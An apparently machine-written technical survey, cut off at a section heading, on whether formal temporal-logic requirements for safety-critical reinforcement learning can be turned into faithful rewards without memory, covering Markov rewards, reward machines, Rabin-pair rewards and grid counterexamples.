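# Can formal requirements be turned into faithful rewards without memory in safety-critical reinforcement learning?

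## From a formal requirement to a reward, and what counts as memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. It acts in an environment, and after each step it observes what happened and receives a number, the reward, which it tries to collect as much of as possible. Engineers of safety-critical systems, such as vehicles, medical devices or robots that work near people, usually write a requirement instead, which a run of the system either meets or breaks. They often write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Somebody has to translate such a requirement into rewards before a learner can work towards it.

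Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that no translation from Rabin automata, a standard machine representation of requirements, to rewards is right in every environment under the usual ways of adding up rewards, unless the reward can use memory beyond the automaton itself. The scope of this result depends on exactly what "requirement", "right" and "memory" mean.

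### Why designers want the requirement in writing

Most rewards are designed by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a study of published reward functions for self-driving cars, reports on eight publications whose authors described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had followed some version of the same routine. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, trained, looked at the resulting behaviour, adjusted the weights or the features, and repeated this until the behaviour seemed satisfactory. Of the ten papers at the centre of the study, only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The study's suspicion that other fields work the same way is based on informal conversations.

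A reward produced this way gives an inspector nothing to check the finished system against. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for starting from a logical formula instead. People find it more natural to describe behaviour over a whole run than to assign rewards to single steps. Anyone can check afterwards, independently of the training, whether the learned behaviour satisfies the formula. The learning algorithm can also exploit the formula's structure from the start, whereas it discovers hand-written rewards only by exploring. More recently, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that existing safe-learning methods need constraints written as analytic inequalities over state and action, and proposes computing the safety costs from violations of temporal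 formulas.

This section's running example is a requirement from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018): always avoid the trap, and eventually stay at the goal. A designer who tunes rewards by hand might give a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and a penalty of 10 for each step in the trap. Before any discounting, eleven steps at the goal then outweigh one step in the trap. The written requirement allows no such trade-off, because a single step in the trap violates it however long the robot then stays at the goal.

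### Environments, policies and totals

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. States (in some papers, transitions) also have labels such as *goal* or *trap*, and requirements can refer only to these labels. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions.

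The learner knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues model its access to the environment as a simulator with two commands. *Reset* returns the environment to the initial state. *Step* performs an action, draws the next state with the true probabilities, and outputs that state. The simulator may be the physical robot itself.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may look at the entire history and may toss coins. A positional policy does neither: it picks one fixed action in each state. (Many papers write "strategy" for policy.)

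A policy produces an infinite sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and an aggregator turns the sequence into one number. Two aggregators dominate. The discounted sum is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i, \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The long-run average is the limit of $\frac{1}{t}(r_0+\dots+r_{t-1})$ as $t$ grows, or the lower limit where these averages never settle. The value of a policy is the expectation of the aggregate.

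With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 10 and an average of 1. If the same stream starts ten steps late, the discounted sum drops to about 3.5, while the average stays at 1. A reward of 1 at every tenth step, beginning with the first, has a discounted sum of about 1.5 and an average of 0.1. The discounted sum depends mostly on the early steps, while the average ignores any finite beginning. Under either aggregator, every finite MDP has an optimal positional policy.

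### Requirements on infinite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from labels, the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and a few operators about time. X means "at the next step" and U means "until". F, "finally", means that something holds now or at some later step. G, "globally", means that it holds now and at every later step. Some formulas, read aloud:

- G ¬trap: at no step is the robot in the trap.
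- F G goal: from some step onwards, the robot is always at the goal.
- G F charger: at every step, a visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot visits the charger infinitely often.

F G goal requires the robot to eventually reach the goal and stay there, while G F goal lets it leave any number of times as long as it always returns. The running example is (F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap). If two runs both avoid the trap, one that reaches the goal at step 1,000 and stays there satisfies the formula just as well as one that does so at step 3.

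LTL formulas belong to the wider class of omega-regular requirements, which are all the yes-or-no conditions on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. The value of a policy under such a requirement is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of the policy meets the condition.

That number does not depend on how often the good event happens. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this in the 2018 paper with two policies. The first guarantees an accepting step (one that counts towards the requirement) every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second makes every step an accepting one; otherwise it produces none. The satisfaction probabilities are therefore 1 and 0.5. If the designer gives a reward of 1 per accepting step and the learner maximises the long-run average, the policies score 0.1 and 0.5, so the learner picks the second, which is less likely to satisfy the requirement.

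### Automata and their acceptance conditions

An automaton for infinite runs has finitely many states. At each step it reads the current labels and moves. It is deterministic if the labels and the present state fix the next state. Since the run never ends, there is no last state to inspect, and acceptance depends on which states recur, that is, appear infinitely often. Some papers attach the condition to recurring transitions, with the same idea. Four acceptance conditions matter here, in the conventions of the 2022 paper:

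- Büchi: the designer marks a set of states, and a run is accepting if at least one of them recurs. Example: visit the charger infinitely often.
- Parity: each state has a number, its priority, and a run is accepting if the highest recurring priority is odd. Example: with priority 1 for charging, 2 for hitting a wall and 0 for everything else, the robot must charge forever and hit walls only finitely often.
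- Rabin: the condition consists of pairs of sets, one red and one green. A run is accepting if for at least one pair no red state recurs and some green state does. Example: settle in room A for good, or settle in room B for good, with one pair per room.
- Streett: the pairs look the same, but every pair must be in order, meaning that no red state recurs or some green state does. Example: each of two clients who keeps asking keeps getting answers, where requests are red and answers green.

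A run fails a Rabin condition exactly when it meets the Streett condition with red and green exchanged. Notation varies between papers. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, uses G for the states that may appear only finitely often, while the 2022 paper uses G for the green states.

Deterministic parity, Rabin and Streett automata can each express every omega-regular requirement, but deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some of them, the standard example being F G goal. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express F G goal by guessing when the robot has settled in the goal, and the run fails if the robot leaves after the guess. In a learning problem, the guess can become an extra action for the learner. But the learner has to guess without seeing the future, and for some automata this lowers the best satisfaction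 probability it can reach. An automaton is called good for MDPs if no such loss occurs. Shao works with these automata and gives one for a formula of the same form as the running example.

### A product, built by hand

To track a requirement during learning, one runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each state of this combination, called the product, pairs an environment state with an automaton state.

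In a small example, a robot moves between three cells of a building: a hall, a goal and a trap. It starts in the hall, where it can choose between two routes. The short route leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and into the trap with probability 0.1. The detour leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the hall. At the goal, the robot can stay or return to the hall. From the trap, it can climb back to the hall.

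The automaton for (F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) needs three states. As long as the robot has never been in the trap, the automaton is in *home* when the robot is at the goal and in *away* when it is not. Once the robot enters the trap, the automaton moves to *broken* and stays there. One Rabin pair suffices, in which *away* and *broken* are red and *home* is green.

The product starts in (hall, away). If the robot takes the short route and falls, the environment moves to the trap, the automaton reads the label *trap* and moves to *broken*, and the new pair is (trap, broken). When the robot climbs out, the pair becomes (hall, broken). Repeating this for every action gives the whole product.

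| Pair | Action | Next pair, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, away) | short route | (goal, home) 0.9; (trap, broken) 0.1 |
| (hall, away) | detour | (goal, home) 0.5; (hall, away) 0.5 |
| (goal, home) | stay | (goal, home) 1 |
| (goal, home) | leave | (hall, away) 1 |
| (trap, broken) | climb out | (hall, broken) 1 |
| (hall, broken) | short route | (goal, broken) 0.9; (trap, broken) 0.1 |
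| (hall, broken) | detour | (goal, broken) 0.5; (hall, broken) 0.5 |
| (goal, broken) | stay | (goal, broken) 1 |
| (goal, broken) | leave | (hall, broken) 1 |

Of the nine conceivable pairs, five can occur. The hall now appears twice, once with a clean record and once without.

An end component is a set of states and actions in which a policy can remain forever while visiting all of it. The pair (goal, home) with the action *stay* is an accepting end component, because only a green state recurs there. The pairs (hall, away) and (goal, home), with the actions *detour* and *leave*, form a rejecting one, because a robot that goes back and forth forever keeps returning to the red state *away*. Every end component made of *broken* pairs is also rejecting. A run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1, so the highest probability of satisfying the requirement equals the highest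 probability of settling in an accepting end component. Taking the detour until it works and then staying achieves 1, because the chance of still being in the hall after $n$ attempts is $0.5^n$. Taking the short route and then staying achieves 0.9.

### What makes a translation faithful

A translation is faithful if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues define the translation as taking the states, actions, initial state, labels and requirement, and returning a reward specification. The guarantee must then hold for all transition probabilities $P$. The converse need not hold, so only some of the policies that maximise the satisfaction probability may also maximise the reward.

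In the building, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the goal and 0 for every other step, and scores a policy by its long-run average reward. The robot that takes detours and then stays at the goal gets an average of 1. A robot that takes the short route, climbs out whenever it falls, tries again and finally stays also reaches the goal with probability 1, so its average is 1 too. Both policies maximise the reward, but the second satisfies the requirement with probability only 0.9, so this reward is unfaithful. If the designer rewards only steps that end in the pair (goal, home), the first robot gets 1 and the second gets 0.9, so the second policy no longer maximises the reward.

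Even the repaired reward can fail to match the requirement. A robot could leave the goal after 10 steps, come back by the detour, leave again after 100 steps, then after 1,000, and so on. Its average reward is still 1, but it never settles at the goal, so its satisfaction probability is 0. No positional policy behaves like this, so an algorithm that outputs only positional policies would never return such a policy. Whether a reward is faithful can therefore depend on whether we consider all policies or only positional ones.

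The 2022 paper's condition covers every pair of policies, not just the best ones. One policy should have a lower satisfaction probability than the other exactly when it has a lower expected reward, up to an error ε that suitable parameter values can make arbitrarily small. Read literally, the condition fails for a policy compared with itself, because its reward is always below that same reward plus ε. The sensible reading is that the rewards should approximately reproduce the ranking of all policies by satisfaction probability.

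The reward needs to work for every $P$ because the learner cannot tell in advance which building it is in. A designer who had the table above could use a discounted sum and penalize the short route heavily. But in another building, where the detour ends in the trap with probability 0.2 and at the goal otherwise, the same penalty would push the robot from a route with satisfaction probability 0.9 to one with 0.8. A designer who knew the probabilities would hardly need a learner, since standard algorithms can find the accepting end components and compute the policy most likely to reach them.

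The product passes this test because a program can simulate it without knowing any probabilities. The program calls *step* on the real environment, reads the label of the new state and updates the automaton. The parameters can still depend on $P$, however. Some translations are correct for a discount factor close enough to 1, and how close it must be varies with the environment. Alur and colleagues point out that such results show that a correct parameter value exists but don't give a way to compute it. The 2022 definition allows this dependence because it requires only the form of the reward, not the parameter values, to be the same for every MDP.

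### Three things that "memory" can mean

"Memoryless" has at least two meanings in this literature, and confusing them makes some theorems seem to contradict each other.

Without memory, the reward for a step depends only on the state the robot leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. These three make up a transition, and a reward that depends only on them is called a Markov reward. A step from the hall to the goal earns the same reward whether or not the robot has been in the trap. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses "memoryless" in this sense. Given an environment and an omega-regular requirement, can one always assign rewards to the transitions so that every reward-maximising policy is also best for the requirement?

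The 2022 paper uses the word differently. In its memoryless translations, the reward depends only on the automaton's current step (the state it leaves, the labels it reads, the state it enters) and on fixed parameters. Such a reward can still reflect the past through the automaton's state. For example, it can be positive for entering *home* but zero once the automaton is in *broken*. A policy that is positional in the product can also need memory in the building, because it may act differently in (hall, away) and (hall, broken). Hahn and colleagues still call the translation memoryless because it stores nothing about the past beyond the automaton's state. The question is then for which acceptance conditions a designer can always find one reward function on the automaton's steps that is faithful in every environment. The answer may differ between two automata that express the same requirement,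 since their states can record different facts about the past.

Memory beyond the automaton is any further information the reward may depend on. Shao's product has a third component, a counter that goes up at each visit to an accepting state until it reaches a cap, and the reward may vary with the count. Shao introduces it to guide exploration, with small rewards for the first few visits and larger ones later. Replacing a Rabin automaton with a bigger automaton for the same requirement also adds memory relative to the Rabin automaton. The most general device of this kind is the reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes what happens as input and gives rewards that depend on its own state. A Markov reward is a reward machine with a single state. The reward machines that Alur and colleagues call abstract take only the labels as input, so one machine can serve many environments. Others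 take the full transition, including the actual states and, in some versions, the action. The remaining questions are how much extra memory is enough to make a reward faithful, and whether labels alone are enough input for that memory.

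## Rewards that see only the environment, and the task of visiting a place exactly once

For some requirements, no Markov reward (one that depends only on the environment's current transition) is faithful. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows this with a two-state environment in which a car should visit a petrol station exactly once.

### One stop and no stop have the same average

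The car starts on the road, where it can stay or drive to the station. From the station it drives back to the road. All transitions are deterministic. The step into the station carries the label *petrol*. The LTL requirement (¬petrol) U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol) means that *petrol* must occur at one step and at no step before or after it.

In this environment, a Markov reward consists of three numbers: $x$ for staying on the road, $y$ for driving to the station and $z$ for driving back. A car that never goes to the station earns $x$ at every step, so its long-run average is $x$. A car that goes once earns $y$ and $z$ once each and $x$ at all other steps, so its long-run average is also $x$. Raising $y$ does not change this. With $y = 100$ and $x = z = 0$, the car that goes once has an average of 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after a million. In the limit its average is 0, the same as for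 the car that never goes.

Every policy that is certain to meet the requirement eventually stays on the road, so its average reward is $x$. If such a policy maximises the reward, so does never visiting the place, which meets the requirement with probability 0. Therefore, no choice of the three numbers gives a faithful reward. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help the designer, since they are all 1 here and the argument already covers rewards designed specifically for this environment.

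A discounted sum does count the single trip, but it fails too. Let $N = x/(1-\gamma)$ be the value of never going and $A = (y+\gamma z)/(1-\gamma^2)$ the value of driving back and forth forever. Going once, straight away, is worth

$$y + \gamma z + \gamma^2 \frac{x}{1-\gamma} = (1-\gamma^2)\,A + \gamma^2 N.$$

The value of going exactly once is a weighted average of the values of never going and of driving back and forth, so it can never exceed both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $y = 1$ and $x = z = 0$, never going is worth 0, going once is worth 1, and driving back and forth is worth about 5.3. With $y = -1$, the order is reversed and never going is best.

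The same conclusion follows from Bellman's principle that every choice an optimal policy makes must be optimal when it is made. A car that stops once chooses to drive at one moment on the road and to stay at all later ones. The environment and the reward are the same each time, so if the car's behaviour is optimal, driving and staying are both optimal on the road. Always staying is therefore also optimal.

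Both failures occur because a Markov reward always has an optimal positional policy, but the car has only two positional policies, always stay and always drive, and each violates the requirement.

### A counter with three states

A reward machine solves the task with three states that count the visits so far: none, one, or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins on the road with the count at one, and 0 for every other step.

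| Behaviour | Meets the requirement | Average under a Markov reward | Average under the reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go | no | $x$ | 0 |
| Go once | yes | $x$ | 1 |
| Go twice, then stay | no | $x$ | 0 |
| Drive back and forth forever | no | $(y+z)/2$ | 0 |

A run averages 1 if the car stops exactly once and 0 otherwise. Any policy's expected average therefore equals its probability of satisfying the requirement, so the machine ranks all policies correctly.

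If the designer uses the same machine with a discounted sum, the best policy is still the right one, but some behaviours that violate the requirement score higher than some that satisfy it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that immediately makes its only visit to the station earns 8.1, the maximum. A car that waits ten steps before its only visit earns 2.8. A car that goes immediately, stays on the road for 50 steps and then drives to the station again earns about 8.06, although it violates the requirement.

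The learner needs access to the count as well as the reward. On the road, it has to drive when the count is zero and stay when the count is one, which it cannot do if it observes only the car's location.

### Other tasks without a Markov reward

The petrol station belongs to a wider debate about the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this claim for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They considered only positional policies, and counted a reward as expressing a task if the discounted values from the start state agree with the task. For each kind, they found a task and an environment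 in which no Markov reward expresses that task.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. This is like a robot that passes two doors and should close exactly one of them. The reward at the second door cannot depend on what the robot did at the first, so closing the first door adds a fixed amount $d_1$ to the robot's total, and closing the second adds $d_2$, compared with leaving them open. Both amounts must be positive for closing either door alone to beat closing neither. But then closing both doors adds $d_1 + d_2$, which is more than closing only one.

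A faithful translation needs less than this. If $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = -1$, the only optimal policy closes just the first door, which meets the requirement. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the same method works for any single positional policy, with a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The method fails for the car because no positional policy stops exactly once. It also requires the designer to know in advance a good policy, which the learner was supposed to find.

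Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward where one exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less because of the discount. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with these frequencies as weights.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
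3. Use linear programming to find rewards that make all acceptable policies equally good and better than every fringe policy by a margin $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible.
4. If $\epsilon$ is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise report that none exist.

The fringe is enough because improving any bad policy one state at a time can turn it into an optimal one, and this path has to cross the fringe to enter the acceptable set. For the doors, the equality condition gives $d_1 = d_2 = d$. Beating the robot that closes neither door requires $d \ge \epsilon$, and beating the one that closes both requires $d \ge 2d + \epsilon$, which means $d \le -\epsilon$. Together these require $\epsilon \le 0$, so the algorithm correctly reports that there is no such reward.

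The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs the transition probabilities. This is a serious limitation here because the study also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. The study also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less similar. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although engineers would not ask for a random set of policies.

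Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones, because a learner rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. They use discounted sums of rewards and study three classes of task.

In multi-objective tasks, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them. A single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes both "safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker" and "as fast as possible, given a minimum level of safety".

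In a risk-sensitive task, the designer might prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher expected total of 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can reproduce the effect of applying such a function to the first reward's totals. Under that condition, if two Markov rewards order all conceivable trajectories the same way, the totals of one are a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where no interior state can recur, so the agent's path can be identified from its current state.

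Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". If the environment is known, a suitable reward exists for such a task, but no single reward works in all environments unless the task is equivalent to a non-modal one. Adding history to the reward is not enough in general, because the same run so far can occur both in an environment that allows a return and in one that does not. LTL cannot express these tasks either, since its formulas are only about what happens on the run, so a requirement written in LTL already omits the ability to return before it is translated into a reward.

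### Putting the count into the state

Defenders of scalar reward can reasonably reply that the state in the petrol station example was too small. "On the road" covers both a car that has yet to stop and one that has already stopped, which are different situations for this task. If the state is the pair of position and count, the car can reach five pairs. The machine's rewards depend only on the current pair, so they are Markov again, standard algorithms apply, and a positional policy on the pairs solves the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines in general as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov.

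In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give this reply a general foundation. They start from a designer's preferences among finite histories and among lotteries over them, and assume that these preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the usual conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The axioms guarantee a utility function $u$ such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step causes.

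For the car, let $u$ be 1 if the history contains exactly one stop and 0 otherwise. The first stop then gets a reward of 1, the second gets −1, and every other step gets 0. Without discounting, the total reward so far always equals $u$, so a single number per step is enough, as long as it can depend on the history.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. The car's task violates this axiom. A history with one stop is better than a history with none by 1 unit of utility. If a stop is put in front of both, the first has two stops and the second has one, so the second is now better by 1 and the factor would have to be −1. The two-state task behind the doors violates the same axiom, and a larger state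 solves the problem there too.

Some preferences violate the original four axioms, and adding memory does not fix this. Bowling and colleagues show this for problems with a constraint on an expected value. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible with a crash probability of at most 5%. A slow plan delivers 10 parcels a day without risk, and a fast plan delivers 20 with a crash probability of 10%. The firm must choose the slow plan. Now suppose a coin toss cancels the day's work half the time. The fast plan's overall crash probability drops to 5%, so the firm switches to it. The independence axiom forbids this switch, because the coin affects both plans equally. Maximising a satisfaction probability avoids the problem, since a probability is the expected value of a number that is 1 when the run meets the requirement and 0 when it does not.

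Strict priorities, such as safety before speed, violate a different axiom called continuity, which says that a small enough risk of a worse outcome can always be outweighed. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences need a two-part reward whose first part always takes precedence. Optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with scalar rewards, unlike optimal policies for constrained problems. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends more broadly that researchers be open to other ways of expressing goals.

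*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the latest review, treats rewards as a notation and preferences over behaviour as their meaning. It informally restates the 2021 theorem as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is too strong, since the original theorem is only that some environments have such sets. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a designer can make either action better or both equal, which covers every possible set.

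### Who decides what to store

Enlarging the state works for the car because we already know to track the number of stops. A designer who does not know this could store the full history, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Even this tiny environment has 17,711 after 20 steps, where three counts would be enough. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their history-based reward needs complete memory in general, and that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

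Storing too little also fails when the aggregator is the long-run average. If the designer records only whether the car has ever stopped at the station, a car that stops once and a car that stops twice both end up on the road with the same record, so they have the same average reward. With a discounted sum, that one bit is enough in this environment. The designer can give a reward of 1 for staying on the road after the first stop and −100 for driving to the station again. The right amount of memory therefore depends on the aggregator as well as the requirement.

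Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove faced this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors*, an older planning paper, with a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They observed that one can always add variables to the state to track requests, but that choosing them well by hand takes considerable cleverness, especially if the state must stay small. They instead write the rewarded behaviour as a temporal formula about the past and let an algorithm work out what to store.

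In the car example, the formula should hold whenever there has been exactly one stop so far. If the car is stopping now, the formula holds only if there was no earlier stop. Otherwise, it holds only if it already held one step ago. The program therefore has to store two facts: whether there has been any stop, and whether there has been exactly one. The second can't be true without the first, so three combinations are possible: no stops, one stop, and more than one. These are the states of the reward machine, so they follow from the formula and don't have to be guessed.

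An automaton built from an LTL formula serves the same purpose. The Rabin automaton for the petrol station has one state for each of the three counts, with "one" green and no state red. A designer can give a reward of 1 for every step that begins in "one" and ignore the car's position. With long-run averages, this reward is faithful in every environment. The count never goes down, so each run eventually settles on one value, and the run meets the requirement exactly when that value is "one".

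This translation is memoryless in Hahn and colleagues' sense. The car example therefore rules out rewards based on the environment alone, but it does not show that a reward ever needs more memory than the automaton provides. The general translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also stores the transitions seen so far. Many Rabin automata lack the property that makes the car example easy, because their runs can alternate between red and green states forever.

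## The 2014 reward built from Rabin pairs, and two grids where it fails

When a run can keep alternating between red and green states, an obvious reward is positive for green states and negative for red ones. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) bases its translation on this idea. Hahn and colleagues credit the paper with the first attempt to turn omega-regular requirements into rewards for model-free learning, but they also found two small environments in which the translation fails.

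### One reward for each pair

The method has four steps:

1. Translate the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and form the product with the environment.
2. For each Rabin pair, define a separate reward on the product states: a positive number in green states, a negative number in red states and 0 everywhere else.
3. For each pair, learn a policy that maximises the discounted sum of that pair's reward, with a discount factor close to 1.
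4. For each learned policy, find the sets of product states in which a run can end up, and check whether all of them meet the Rabin condition.

Suppose green states give a reward of 1 and red states give a penalty of $R$. In the building with the hall, the goal and the trap, *home* is green and *away* and *broken* are red. A robot that takes the detour until it works and then stays has a long-run average reward of 1. A robot that takes the short route once and then stays where it can has an average of $0.9 - 0.1R$, because every *broken* state is red. The reward therefore ranks the right policy first for any penalty $R$.

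In other cases the penalty must be large. Suppose a robot can either stay in a green place but slip into a red state once every 100 steps, or follow a routine that avoids red but is green only every second step. The first option violates the requirement but earns an average reward of $(99-R)/100$ per step, compared with 0.5 for the second, so the penalty $R$ must exceed 49 for the second to earn more. If slips are rarer, $R$ must be larger. The right penalty therefore depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as the right discount factor does in other translations.

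Sadigh and colleagues claim that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a Rabin pair for which any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward will find such a policy, provided the discount factor is at least some $\gamma^* < 1$ and the penalty is heavy enough.

Read literally, the claim is too strong even for very simple environments. Suppose a robot can either stay in a neutral state forever or cross one red state and then remain in green ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, crossing is worth $8.1 - 0.9R$ and staying is worth 0, so staying is better for any penalty $R$ above 9. The same happens at every fixed discount factor once the penalty is large enough. In the proof, the penalty is chosen first and then a discount factor to suit it, which avoids the problem and is the more charitable way to read the claim.

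In the paper's first case study, a robot on a 5×5 grid had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. With rewards of 500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98, the learner converged over 600 trials to a policy that met this requirement. In the second, a controller for two signalised intersections had to keep queues short and respect a minimum green time, and after learning it often met the requirement in simulation. But both automata had only one Rabin pair, so neither study could reveal a problem with using several pairs.

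### A grid with two acceptable places to settle

Hahn and colleagues published their counterexamples in 2019. The counterexamples use long-run average reward, but they also test a claim about high discount factors, because in a finite MDP with fixed rewards, a positional policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 also has the highest average reward. If every policy with the highest average fails the requirement, the claim is false.

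The first environment has four cells in a square. The robot starts in a cell without a label. The other cell in its row has the label $g_0$, the other cell in its column has the label $g_1$, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label $b$. In every cell the robot can *rest*, which leaves it where it is, or *go*, which moves it along the row with probability $p$ and along the column with probability $1-p$. The requirement is

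$$[(\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\, g_0) \lor (\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\, g_1)] \land \mathsf{G}\,\neg b,$$

so the robot must settle in the $g_0$ cell or in the $g_1$ cell, and must never enter the $b$ cell.

The robot goes once, lands in one of the two acceptable cells and rests there forever, so it succeeds with probability 1 for any $p$.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each acceptable cell. Its red and green marks are on transitions, where the 2014 paper has them on states, but for long-run averages this makes no difference. The two rewards are:

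| Cell the robot leaves or rests in | Reward from the $g_0$ pair | Reward from the $g_1$ pair |
|---|---|---|
| start | $-R$ | $-R$ |
| $g_0$ cell | 1 | $-R$ |
| $g_1$ cell | $-R$ | 1 |
| $b$ cell, and any cell after a visit to it | 0 | 0 |

Consider a learner that uses the $g_0$ reward. If its first move takes it to the $g_1$ cell, resting there costs $R$ at every step, although this would satisfy the requirement. Moving on is better for the average. From the $g_1$ cell, *go* leads back to the start with probability $1-p$, where the robot can try again, and into the forbidden cell with probability $p$. Let $v$ be the probability that the robot eventually settles in the $g_0$ cell. It gets there directly with probability $p$, or it moves to the $g_1$ cell, returns to the start and is back where it began, so

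$$v = p + (1-p)^2\, v, \qquad v = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

A learner that uses the $g_1$ reward does the same with rows and columns exchanged. It reaches its preferred cell directly with probability $1-p$ and gets a second chance with probability $p^2$:

$$w = (1-p) + p^2\, w, \qquad w = \frac{1-p}{1-p^2} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

At $p = 1/2$, both policies succeed with probability 2/3. At $p = 0.9$, they succeed with probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.53. A designer who runs both rewards and keeps the better policy therefore does worst at $p = 1/2$, where the robot ends up in the forbidden cell a third of the time even though it could have avoided it with certainty.

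A different penalty would not help. At $p = 1/2$, the correct policy averages $(1-R)/2$ under the $g_0$ reward, while the policy that keeps trying to reach the $g_0$ cell averages $2/3$. Even without any penalty, the correct policy only gets $1/2$. The automaton gives no penalty in the forbidden cell, so ending up there is penalized less than resting in an acceptable cell. But if every step after a visit to $b$ also carries the penalty $R$, the policy that keeps trying for $g_0$ still averages $2/3 - R/3$, which is more than the correct policy's $(1-R)/2$. The $g_0$ reward then gives the same penalty in the forbidden cell as in the $g_1$ cell, so the robot loses no reward by leaving the $g_1$ cell.

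The check in step 4 would reject both policies, so nobody would mistake them for policies that succeed with certainty. But a designer who relied on the 2014 theorem would conclude that no such policy exists and might settle for one of these two, especially since the paper also recommends the method for requirements that no policy can satisfy with probability 1. For such requirements, Sadigh and colleagues left open the conjecture that, with suitable weights, the method maximises the satisfaction probability. Adding a first step to the grid that leads into the forbidden cell with probability 0.1, and otherwise to the start, refutes this too. The best satisfaction probability is then 0.9, but at $p = 1/2$ each of the two rewards leads to a policy with satisfaction probability 0.6.

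The proof's error is in its first proposition, which the paper states without proof. According to it, a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 exactly when a single pair fits every set of states in which the run can end up. The correct condition is that each such set is fitted by some pair, which may differ from set to set. On the grid, the correct policy ends up in the $g_0$ cell on some runs and in the $g_1$ cell on others, and no single pair fits both.

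Fixing this by adding the two rewards together would create a new problem, because every step in a $g_0$ or $g_1$ cell would then earn $1-R$. If a $g_0$ cell is next to a $g_1$ cell, a robot that alternates between them forever would violate the requirement but earn as much as one that settles in either.

### A grid where more frequent visits outweigh a risk

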